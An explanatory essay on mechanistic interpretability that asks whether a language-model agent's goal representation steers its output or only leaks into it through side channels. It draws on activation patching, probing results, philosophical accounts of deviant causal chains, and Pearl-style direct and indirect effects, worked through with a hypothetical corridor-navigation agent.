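# Direct and indirect effects in neural networks: does a goal representation steer the output or only leak into it?

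## A neural network as a causal system, and two ways a goal can reach an output

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate values, and researchers can read or overwrite any of those values while the network runs. They can show that a value affects the output by changing it, letting the network finish, and comparing the new output with the old one. They need to do more work to find the route by which the value affects the output, and for a network that pursues goals, that route may be what they most want to know.

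Suppose an agent built on a language model stands in a corridor with a door at each end. It receives a map showing room A on the left and room B on the right, along with an instruction to reach one of the rooms, and it must answer "left" or "right". The agent contains a goal representation, an internal pattern that carries information about the state of affairs it is to bring about, here being in room A or room B. In one possible network, later parts combine this pattern with the map, work out which door leads to the room, and raise the score of the matching word. In another, the pattern for room A raises the score of "left", the pattern for room B raises the score of "right", and the map plays no part. Both networks answer correctly with this map, but if someone swaps the rooms on it, only the first network still answers correctly.

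In the map-using network, the goal representation steers the output, meaning that it acts through the computation that selects an output suited to the goal in the current situation. In the other network, it affects the output through a side channel, a route that plays no part in that selection. Philosophers of action discuss a similar problem, deviant causal chains, in which an intention causes the intended act in the wrong way. A side channel need not be a malfunction. If room A was on the left in every training example, the shortcut works as well as the map during training, and the network's test scores will look perfect as long as the rooms stay in the same places.

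### What a transformer computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. Its weights are learned in training and stay the same from one input to the next.

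*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as having two parts. The attention heads come first, and they move information from the position of one token to the position of another. Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately and can combine the information that has arrived there. In the corridor example, attention heads would have to bring the goal and the map to the same position before an MLP could work out a direction from them.

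Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream. This is a running total that the network keeps at every token position. A component never replaces the total. It reads from it, computes something, and adds the result, so that after the last layer

final stream = token vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later component deletes it. If an early head writes "room A" into the stream, that information may still be there dozens of layers later, whether or not any component reads it. Because the stream is a sum, every component also contributes directly to the output. A head that copies the goal to the last position may therefore shift the answer without any later component using the goal.

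Elhage and colleagues analyzed networks small enough for this to be visible in the weights. They showed that a one-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs amounts to a table of common word pairs plus a set of rules of the form "if this word appeared earlier and that word is the current one, a third word becomes more likely". Such a rule could tie "room A" in the instruction to "left" in the answer. For a given amount of attention, the head's contribution depends only on the earlier word, so the map doesn't affect which answer becomes more likely, and the rule is a nearly pure side channel. Real models have MLPs and many layers, so their shortcuts are probably harder to find.

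At the last position, the network converts the final stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters mostly work with the logit difference, the score for one answer minus the score for another. For the corridor agent, this is the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right", which is positive when the agent favors "left" and negative when it favors "right". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the logit difference a natural unit for transformers because whatever a component adds to the stream adds a corresponding amount to the logit difference, apart from a rescaling step. Probabilities lack this property. If "left" and "right" are the only possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "left" from 50% to 88% when the difference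 starts at 0, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% when it starts at 5.

Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both words' scores equally, such as a component that only detects that a direction should come next. However, an intervention that just damages the network also changes the logit difference, because it pushes the two scores closer together. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual scores as well.

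### Observing and intervening

We can draw all this as a computational graph, with a node for every component and an arrow from each component to those that read what it has written. A neural network's program specifies this graph, whereas a causal graph in medicine or economics is a hypothesis that the data may overturn. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) puts it this way: "the compute graph is the causal graph". *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) takes the same view, and calls any variable on a causal route between the input and the output a mediator.

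The graph alone doesn't show how the goal reaches the answer, because an arrow means only that one component can take input from another. The two corridor networks may have the same arrows, but their weights differ, and so does what travels along each arrow. The full graph is also far too large to serve as an explanation, so Mueller and colleagues want researchers to extract a smaller one containing the mediators that matter.

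To find those mediators, researchers can observe the network, recording activations over many inputs and looking for correlations. They can also intervene, setting an activation to a chosen value and letting the network recompute everything that depends on it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small worked example. A network receives the inputs 0 and 1, computes the hidden values −0.34 and 0.94, and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting the first hidden value to 1.34, with the inputs unchanged, raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

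In the corridor example, observation alone could suggest that the goal representation drives the answer when it does not. Suppose another network has a goal representation with no effect on the answer, which is driven by a separate copy of the instruction. The pattern for room A would still accompany the answer "left" every time, because the instruction causes both. Only overwriting the pattern would show that the answer doesn't depend on it.

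Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place such questions on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In their example of refusals, the lowest rung covers whether certain activations are correlated with a model's refusing a request. The middle rung covers whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers single cases, such as which change would have made the model refuse a harmful request it had complied with. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

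### Activation patching

An experimenter who wants to overwrite an activation has to get the new value from somewhere. Zero is one choice, but zero has no special meaning to the network. Activation patching takes the value from another run of the same network on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs:

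1. In the clean run, the network processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a prompt that differs in the relevant respect, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one activation with the stored value from the clean run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the replaced activation matters to the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda scale the result so that 0 is the logit difference of the corrupted run and 1 is that of the clean run. In the corridor example, the clean prompt would ask for room A and the corrupted prompt for room B, with the same map in both. If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that brings it to +2 restores 6 of the 8 points,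 which gives a score of 0.75.

Which components patching finds depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of it finds where the model represents the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it represents the landmark. Similarly, a corridor experiment that changes only the goal will miss any component that processes only the map, since its activations are the same in both runs. Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the answer. The procedure above tests whether the activation is enough to restore it, and the two results can differ.

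### Why decoding a goal does not show that the network uses it

Before patching became common, researchers mostly looked for information inside networks with probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from the activations. Even if a probe can predict from the residual stream which room the corridor agent is to reach, this does not show that the agent uses that information to choose, because the goal can remain in the residual stream without later layers using it.

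In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only training sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense, with 82.8% accuracy in one type of network, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy in a similar comparison fell from about 82% to 61%.

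Within a single network, too, a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the network uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count shapes, then probed and patched it. In the final layers, probes read the total count from an object's position with over 90% accuracy, yet patching that position no longer changed the answer. After the last attention step, such a patch cannot change the answer, because the model takes its answer from a separate summary position. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but replacing an object's activation in a one-object image with the same object's activation from a two-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. So a weak probe result doesn't prove that a network ignores the information.

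Even where a network does use a property, the direction that a probe finds may be the wrong one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for probes that predict a number. Such a probe gives each principal direction of variation in the activations a weight

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, v is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, λ is zero and the weight is c/v. A direction along which the activations hardly vary then gets a huge weight on the strength of a tiny, perhaps accidental, covariance. The probe ends up relying on faint directions that the network itself may never read.

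They tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, using people's birth years. They took the activation for one person, replaced its value along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. With the unpenalized probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, although it decoded birth years less accurately on the data used for fitting. Testing the unpenalized probe on fresh examples would have revealed the problem in Llama, but not in the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In that model, the probe whose direction had no effect on the output still decoded about ten times better than the one that did, even on fresh examples.

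The gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output is sometimes a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B, breaking the activations down into thousands of learned features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference narrowed, with 12.2% flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Some of the probe-only features evidently affected the output too.

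Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes should only be used to suggest which activations might matter, and that an intervention or some other method has to confirm it. That seems right for goals too, because a probe that decodes "room A" from the corridor agent would succeed on the steering network, the side-channel network, and the network whose goal representation has no effect on the output.

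### Exact counterfactuals

Researchers can run a neural network twice on the same input and change only one internal goal between runs. They can't make a person repeat a decision from the same state of mind with only one intention changed, so they compare different people, or the same person at different times, and rely on averages and assumptions to estimate the effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network's computation has no randomness, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. Chatbots' answers vary because the software draws each word at random from the final probabilities, but experimenters take the logit difference before that draw.

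Joshi and colleagues nonetheless regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable with present evidence. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because two different questions are involved. A computer can calculate exactly what this network would have output on this prompt if one vector had been replaced with another. But the patched run shows what the agent would have done if it had been pursuing room B only if the vector carries the goal and nothing else of consequence. An exact answer for one prompt also doesn't extend to other prompts without further runs or assumptions.

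Measuring the goal's effect exactly also does not show which route the effect took. Suppose the steering network and the side-channel network both receive the original map, and each has a logit difference of +4 when the goal is room A and −4 when it is room B. If we patch the goal representation from the room B run into the room A run, the logit difference falls to −4 in both networks. In the steering network, this happens because the computation combines the patched goal with the map and selects the right-hand door, whereas in the side-channel network the patched goal raises the score of "right" directly.

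## Deciding what would count as steering

To tell the two corridor networks apart, a researcher has to know which features make a route count as steering. Philosophers have argued over the same question about people since the 1960s, mostly using hypothetical cases.

The best-known case comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1973 imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so badly that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement that they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally.

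This is a problem for the causal theory of action, which Davidson himself had put forward ten years earlier. On that theory, a person does something intentionally if a desire and a belief that give a reason for doing it also cause it. Davidson needed the causal part because people can have a reason for an act, perform the act, and still not do it for that reason (Keil 2007, *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*). The climber example shows that causation isn't enough. The desire has to cause the act "in the right way", and philosophers still disagree about what that means.

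### Where a causal chain can go wrong

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, distinguishes basic deviance from consequential deviance. In basic deviance, which the climber illustrates, something goes wrong between the mental state and the movement. In consequential deviance, something goes wrong after the behavior has begun. The usual example is a gunman who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Keil points out that the gunman fired the gun intentionally, whereas the climber did nothing intentional.

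Either kind could affect the corridor agent. Suppose its goal is room A, it misreads the map and answers "right", and a wiring fault then turns it left, into room A. Like the gunman, it gets the intended result by luck, and the luck occurs outside the network. Patching experiments examine what happens between the goal representation and the answer, which is where the climber's kind of deviance would occur.

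Some obvious repairs to the causal theory fail, such as requiring that events follow the agent's detailed plan. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that however detailed the plan, someone can invent a new accident that fits it. In one of his examples, Ian plans a bullet's exact path. The bullet follows it to the centimeter, but only because an invisible superhero takes hold of it halfway, so Ian doesn't control the shot.

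Another repair relies on neurophysiologists to one day describe the normal route from desire to movement. Keil objects that they could not sort the deviant routes from the normal ones until somebody told them which were which. He allows that basic deviance may have a physiological signature, but someone would still have to identify the cases first. A complete list of the heads and MLPs between a goal representation and an answer would have the same gap, because it would not show which components are part of steering and which are part of a side channel.

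A stricter rule allows nothing to come between the mental state and the start of the movement. Keil finds that this excludes many clear cases of intentional action. Applied to the corridor agent, the rule could count the shortcut from "room A" to "left" as steering, because the shortcut can be a single step from the goal representation to the output. It would also exclude actual steering, which takes several steps because the agent has to combine the goal with the map first.

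### Sensitivity to the content of the intention

John Bishop proposed in 1989 that an agent controls a movement if, across a wide enough range of intentions, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. Christopher Peacocke had earlier defended a stricter version, in which every difference in the intention corresponds to a distinct difference in the behavior.

Shepherd discusses two objections that Erasmus Mayr raised against such views. In one, a baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and succeeds, but his arm would have moved at the same speed if he had aimed for 69 or 71. He still acts intentionally, so Peacocke's requirement of an exact match is too strict, and a match between ranges has to be enough. Mayr's other objection is harder to answer. It involves a man who can wiggle his ears in only one way and another who can't wiggle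 his, but whose intention to wiggle them on one occasion makes them move by a deviant route. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, so sensitivity to content doesn't distinguish the two men.

The corridor experiment has this weakness too, since one map and two rooms give only two goals and two answers to match up.

Markus Schlosser tried to state more directly what the climber lacks. In the hardest cases, as he describes them in *Bending it Like Beckham*, a mental state causes an intermediate state such as nervousness, which causes the movement. Schlosser requires the mental state to cause the movement in virtue of its content, and he thinks nervousness blocks this because it has no content of the relevant kind. But nerve signals also lack such content, and they come between every intention and bodily movement. Schlosser answers that nerve signals belong to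 a lower level of explanation. At the level of everyday psychology, an intention to raise an arm directly causes the arm to rise, whereas nervousness is an extra step.

He deals similarly with Torbjörn Tännsjö's example of kicking a ball, in which the leg makes many small movements that don't respond to the wish to kick. He says these movements are parts of the kick, and a part of an action can't be its cause. The theory requires the whole kick to respond to the intention, while the motor system handles the details. Transformers have no ready-made everyday description in terms like "kick" and "intention", so researchers have to propose variables such as "goal" and "direction" and then show that the heads and MLPs implement them.

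Di Nucci raises a different objection to Schlosser's solution. The climber's nerves do depend on what he intends, because an intention to have a drink after the climb would hardly have unnerved him, and it is no coincidence that a nervous man loses his grip. This is a good objection to the phrase "in virtue of content", which is too loose, but it is weaker against Bishop's version. Suppose the climber had planned to kill his companion by jerking the rope, which calls for a firm grip. That plan would have been just as upsetting, and his hands would still have slipped. The slip depends on how frightening the intention is, not on which movement it calls for, so his behavior does not differ *correspondingly* when the intended movement differs.

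### The neurophysiologist

Peacocke himself described a case in which sensitivity alone isn't enough for action. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the brain and stimulates the nerves that lead to the muscles, so that the patient's body moves exactly as intended. Peacocke denied that the movement was the patient's action, arguing that agents must originate their own actions. He therefore also required that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions.

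*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this exclusion arbitrary and compares it with Bishop's case of an assistant who holds together the wires connecting a patient's nerves. The causal chain again runs through someone else's intentional action, yet the patient still seems to be the one who moves. Bishop explained the difference by feedback. If the mechanism uses information about how the movement is going, and that information returns to anyone's brain, it must return to the patient's. When the neurophysiologist is in charge, it returns to the neurophysiologist's brain instead. The paper replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient. The feedback would then reach the patient's brain, but the movement would seem no more like the patient's action than before.

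Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, instead considers whether the intervention preserves the patient's established ways of responding to reasons. If the intervener makes the patient act on a desire that the patient's training and habits would have restrained, Magill calls the result "quasi-acting". If the intervener produces exactly what would have happened anyway, the training and habits still have their usual effect, but through a longer causal chain.

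For AI systems, much of this dispute depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Suppose one language model forms a goal, and a second model reads it and picks a suitable action. The goal steers the combined system because it affects the output through a computation that selects an action to suit the goal. This is true whether or not we credit the first model with the action. Inside a single transformer, all the heads and MLPs are part of the same system, so the question of whose action it is hardly arises.

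### Control across circumstances

Shepherd defines non-deviant causation by looking beyond the single occasion to a range of circumstances like it. On his account, an agent's behavior in service of a plan is non-deviantly caused when it meets three conditions:

1. It matches the plan about as closely as this agent normally manages in such circumstances.
2. It came about by causal pathways that, when taken, lead to that degree of match often enough in such circumstances.
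3. The plan is among its causes.

The climber fails the second condition because nerves rarely produce the movement a plan calls for. The man whose ears wiggled once also fails it, because he could not repeat the movement.

Much depends on which circumstances we include. In one of Shepherd's examples, Tormund is both anxious and well rested. His success looks like a fluke compared with other occasions when he is anxious, but normal compared with others when he is rested. To settle this, Shepherd starts from the actual situation with all its relevant features, and only then asks how it might have varied.

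Shepherd accepts some odd results. In one example, an angel balanced on the head of a pin intends to fall, but has a condition that turns its intentions into random movements. Any movement will tip it off, so it always succeeds, and Shepherd counts the fall as non-deviant. A plan that works only 4% of the time can also succeed non-deviantly, provided that its successes come about in the same way as its failures.

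The corridor example closely parallels the angel example. If room A is on the left in every situation we include, the shortcut from "room A" to "left" always works and meets all three of Shepherd's conditions. It fails only if we also include maps with the rooms swapped. A claim that a goal steers a network is therefore incomplete until the researcher says which situations it covers.

Wayne Wu comes closest to describing steering as a kind of selection. An agent can usually act on many things and respond to each in many ways, and Wu calls the task of settling on one pairing the Many-Many Problem. If a stimulus could lead to only one response, that response would be a reflex, which Wu does not count as action. He argues that people solve the problem when their intention directs attention appropriately. Shepherd objects that "appropriately" assumes what Wu set out to explain, since attention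 could go wrong just as the climber's hands did. Researchers who call part of a network its "selection" step face the same objection, and can answer it only by showing what that part does when the goal and the situation change.

### Readiness to correct

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement counts as action when the person guides it as it happens, and that philosophers were wrong to look for the mark of action in what comes before the movement. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to step in. Self-correction alone does not amount to such guidance. Carafa recounts Frankfurt's example of the pupil of the eye, which adjusts to fading light without the person guiding it.

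Di Nucci wants guidance to replace the causal theory. The climber, the gunman and Ian all lack control, so he proposes defining action by control instead of searching for the right kind of mental cause. Alfred Mele had objected that guidance itself depends on mental causes, because the driver can be satisfied with the car's speed only if he wants or intends something about it. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home and have no intention about coasting.

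That answer shows that the driver needs no special intention to coast. But he still has the goal of getting home, which presumably helps determine what he would correct. An agent that gets back on course after a push could be acting by reflex, as the pupil does. If its goal steers it, changing the goal should also change what it corrects *toward*.

### Doubts about finding the right way

Davidson came to think that nobody could spell out the right way for thoughts to cause an intentional action. A full specification would amount to a strict law stating conditions from which an intentional action always follows, and he denied that strict laws could link thoughts to actions.

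Keil shares this pessimism and adds another reason for it, that plans leave most things open. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it. Similarly, the gunman's plan neither allows for the pigs nor rules them out. Only after learning about the pigs can he say that he didn't mean to do it like that. Keil concludes that people can identify deviance only in retrospect. He borrows a check from Christoph Lumer, which is to ask whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication. A soccer player whose shot brushes the goalkeeper on its way into the net presumably would have, so he scored intentionally.

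Keil also sets aside the approach of Peacocke and Bishop, partly because an agent who is deciding what to do can't know how he would have moved with a different intention. This objection matters less for a network, since an experimenter can put in a different goal, run the network again and compare the outputs. Keil's own method works badly for a language model, because the model's statement about what it meant to do is another output, and the goal may have reached that output by a side channel too.

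The remaining doubt is that no experimenter can try every map and every disturbance. Experiments can therefore support a claim of steering over a stated range of situations, but they will never yield a strict law. Shepherd, who believes that his account solves the problem, does not require such a law. He expects people to use rough, probabilistic models of how a situation might vary.

### What the accounts predict for a network

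These philosophers disagree, but they have described things a researcher can test. If Bishop, Peacocke and Schlosser are right about what matters, the output should vary with the content of the goal. If the researcher changes the goal from room A to room B and keeps the map fixed, the answer should be whichever door leads to room B. A corridor with six doors would be a much better test than one with two, because a network is less likely to match six goals to six doors by accident. As with the pitcher, the match needn't be exact. If two rooms are behind the same door, the agent should give the same answer for both.

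From Shepherd's and Wu's accounts, we would expect the output to also vary with the situation while the goal stays the same. If researchers swap the rooms on the map, the answer should switch. They can also change the goal and the map together and measure how much the effect of one depends on the other.

Frankfurt's account adds recovery from disturbance. If someone turns the agent around after its first step, its next answer should change so that it still heads for its goal, whether that is room A or room B. Such recovery is good evidence of steering, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, because an agent that answers once and receives no further input cannot correct itself. Bishop likewise applied his feedback condition only to mechanisms that use feedback.

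In all of these tests, the researcher has to change the goal by overwriting the goal representation. Rewriting the instruction would also affect every route from the instruction to the output that bypasses the representation, so the results would describe the whole network rather than the representation's own effect.

### Three side channels

The corridor shortcut is an example of priming, in which the goal representation raises the score of an associated word regardless of the situation. Priming passes the test of content, since each goal favors its own word, but it fails when the rooms are swapped. It is more like Wu's reflex than like the climber, because priming carries precise information about which goal the agent has, whereas the climber's nervousness did not depend on which movement his plan called for. A criterion designed only to exclude the climber could therefore count priming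 as steering. Schlosser's probably would, because the word's score does seem to rise in virtue of the goal's content.

A goal representation can also affect the output the way the climber's nerves did. Suppose the pattern for room B is unusually large and disrupts the components that read the map, so the network defaults to "right". On the original map, "right" happens to be the correct door for room B, so an experimenter who compares only rooms A and B will see the answer follow the goal. Testing more rooms would expose the coincidence, because every goal that causes the same disruption produces "right", wherever its room is. A random pattern of the same size might well produce "right" too. Looking at the individual scores, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, also helps.

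In the remaining case, the goal representation is idle, and a separate copy of the instruction drives the answer. Nothing flows from the representation to the output, so the side channel strictly starts at the instruction. The route through the copy may use the map, handle swapped rooms and recover from disturbances, so that the network passes every test in which the experimenter changes the goal by changing the instruction. The idle representation is like a reason that a person has but does not act on. Overwriting it leaves the answer unchanged, but a network with a backup copy might also keep its answer when the overwritten representation had been driving the answer.

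A single network can combine these routes. Shepherd allows for partial deviance, in which an agent controls most of a plan's execution but one step succeeds by luck. Similarly, a goal representation might steer the corridor agent through the map while also priming "left". As long as room A stays on the left, both routes favor "left", so a logit difference of +4 could come mostly from steering or mostly from priming.

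## Measuring direct and indirect effects

Claiming that most of a logit difference came through one route requires a rule for dividing an effect between routes. Epidemiologists developed such rules for questions like whether smoking causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure or in other ways too. Interpretability researchers borrowed these rules, which are ambiguous in a way that can make the same component appear responsible for a third of an effect or for most of it.

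### From smokers and patients to Pearl's definitions

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. Suppose we estimate the direct effect of smoking on heart attacks by comparing smokers with nonsmokers who have the same blood pressure. If stress raises both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack, a nonsmoker whose blood pressure is as high as a smoker's is probably under more stress, so the comparison mixes up the effects of smoking and stress.

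Physically holding blood pressure fixed would remove this problem, but the experimenter has to choose the level. Robins and Greenland chose the level each person would have had without smoking and called the remaining effect the pure direct effect, as Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) adopted this definition but called the effect the natural direct effect. He contrasted it with the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter sets the mediator to the same level for everyone.

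The natural and controlled direct effects can differ for the same person. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients who get headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works for him only with aspirin. If we give him the drug but keep his aspirin at zero, as it would be without the drug, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If we give him aspirin whether or not he gets the drug, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect at that dose of aspirin is not zero. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin with the drug needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work without causing headaches needs the natural effect.

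Indirect effects were harder to define. Holding the aspirin fixed blocks the route through aspirin, but the direct route has no variable to hold fixed. Pearl proposed withholding the drug and giving the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken if treated. Any change in his condition must then come from the aspirin.

### The effects in numbers

Let Y(x, m) be the network's output when the input is x and the mediator has the value m, and let M(x) be the value the mediator takes on input x without intervention. The baseline input is 0 and the changed input is 1.

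Suppose that X is 0 when the corridor agent's instruction names no room and 1 when it names room A. The goal representation simply follows the instruction, so M = X, and the logit difference is

Y = X + 2M + 3XM.

The first term is the instruction's influence through the bypass, meaning every route that avoids the goal representation. The second is the goal representation's influence when the bypass stays at baseline. The last term contributes only when both have changed. The four possible combinations give Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 2 and Y(1, 1) = 6, and every effect is a difference between some of these values.

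| Effect | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 6 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 1 + 3m |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 5 |
| Interaction | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) | 3 |

The total effect of 6 is the sum of the natural direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction, or 1 + 2 + 3. It is also the sum of the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect, or 1 + 5, because the total indirect effect includes the interaction.

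If we add the goal representation to a run that otherwise lacks the instruction, we gain 2 points, so its share of the total effect is 2/6, or 33%. If we remove it from a run that has the instruction, we lose 5 points, which makes its share 5/6, or 83%. Both figures are correct. They differ by the 3 points of interaction, which need both the goal representation and the bypass, and nothing in the network determines how to divide those points between the two. We could split them evenly and report 58%, but that would be a convention too.

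Pearl's patient is an extreme case. If aspirin alone does nothing for him, his natural direct effect and pure indirect effect are both zero, and the drug cures him entirely through its interaction with the aspirin.

### One name for two indirect effects

Papers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities, so readers have to check which one each paper means. Pearl used the name for what the table calls the pure indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought these measures to language models, uses it the same way. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) use it for the total indirect effect. In the corridor example, the natural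 indirect effect would be 2 under one definition and 5 under the other.

Ban and colleagues point out the discrepancy themselves. They studied whether models distinguish "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which they may have done only together. They defined the direct and indirect effects so that the two add up to the total effect even when components interact. Their indirect effect already includes the interaction, so the sum doesn't show how large the interaction is.

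The ambiguity can also enter through the choice of baseline. Pearl proved that

total effect = natural direct effect − natural indirect effect of the reverse change,

using his own sense of "natural indirect effect". In the corridor example, the reverse change starts with the instruction for room A and takes it away. The mediator alone then lowers the output from 6 to 1, an effect of −5, and 1 − (−5) = 6. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign, so this difference becomes an ordinary sum. In a nonlinear one, swapping the two prompts turns a 2 into a 5. An experiment that compares an instruction for room A with one for room B has no natural baseline, so the experimenter could label the prompts either way.

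Activation patching measures one indirect effect or the other, depending on its direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues spell out the match:

- In denoising, the network runs on the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter inserts the mediator's value from the clean run. The change in output is the pure indirect effect, which is 2 in the example.
- In noising, the network runs on the clean prompt, and the experimenter inserts the mediator's value from the corrupted run. The loss in output is the total indirect effect, which is 5.

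Here the clean prompt is the changed input and the corrupted prompt is the baseline. Denoising therefore tests whether the goal representation is enough, and noising tests whether it is necessary. Their results differ by exactly the interaction. On Zhang and Nanda's scale, denoising scores 0.33, while noising removes 0.83 of the effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring how important a component is. Mueller and colleagues' general formula for the indirect effect compares an ordinary run with one where the experimenter has changed the mediator. The formula covers both directions, so when a paper cites it without specifying which prompt the network was running on, readers can't tell which effect was measured. The safest practice is to run all four combinations and report the interaction separately.

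### The assumption that networks do not need

Epidemiologists can't run all four combinations. The natural direct effect depends on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a person who receives the treatment but whose mediator has the value it would have had without treatment. Researchers can't observe this outcome directly, because once they treat a patient, they can't see how much aspirin he would have taken untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which gives each person both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The trial may show how much aspirin a patient takes in each condition, but it never combines the drug with the amount of aspirin he takes without it.

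Pearl's solution assumes cross-world independence. In its simplest form, this means that Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0) for every m. In the aspirin case, how well a patient would do with the drug and a given dose of aspirin must be unrelated to how much aspirin he would take without the drug. The assumption is called cross-world because it connects two incompatible situations, one in which he gets the drug and one in which he doesn't. If it holds, researchers can measure the direct effect at each level of the mediator and average the results, weighting each level by how common it is among untreated people. Pearl also allows a weaker version, in which independence has to hold only among people who share certain background traits.

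Suppose a drug cures half of all patients only if they take aspirin and the other half only if they don't, and no one recovers without the drug. Half of the patients take aspirin when untreated, and all of them do when treated. If the people who take aspirin when untreated are exactly those who need it for the drug to work, then treating everyone without changing their aspirin habits would cure everybody. If they are the other half, it would cure nobody. Trials that assign both drug and aspirin at random cannot distinguish these two populations, because in each the drug cures 50% of patients with aspirin and 50% without. Researchers who assumed cross-world independence would estimate a natural direct effect of 50 percentage points, when the true effect is 100 in one population and 0 in the other.

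Robins and Richardson also constructed a case in which a researcher who relied on Pearl's assumption would get the natural direct effect wrong, and no experiment on the treatment, the mediator and the outcome could reveal the error. They note that critics with a strict view of testability regard such a quantity as unscientific.

This difficulty doesn't arise in a deterministic network, because the experimenter can compute Y(1, M(0)) directly. They run the baseline prompt and store M(0), then run the changed prompt with M(0) written over the mediator. The natural direct effect for that pair of prompts is Y(1, M(0)) minus the baseline output, and the average effect is the mean of these differences over all pairs, regardless of how M(0) and Y(1, m) are related across them. The experimenter still needs to check that the network behaves normally with this mix of activations, which might never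 occur in an ordinary run.

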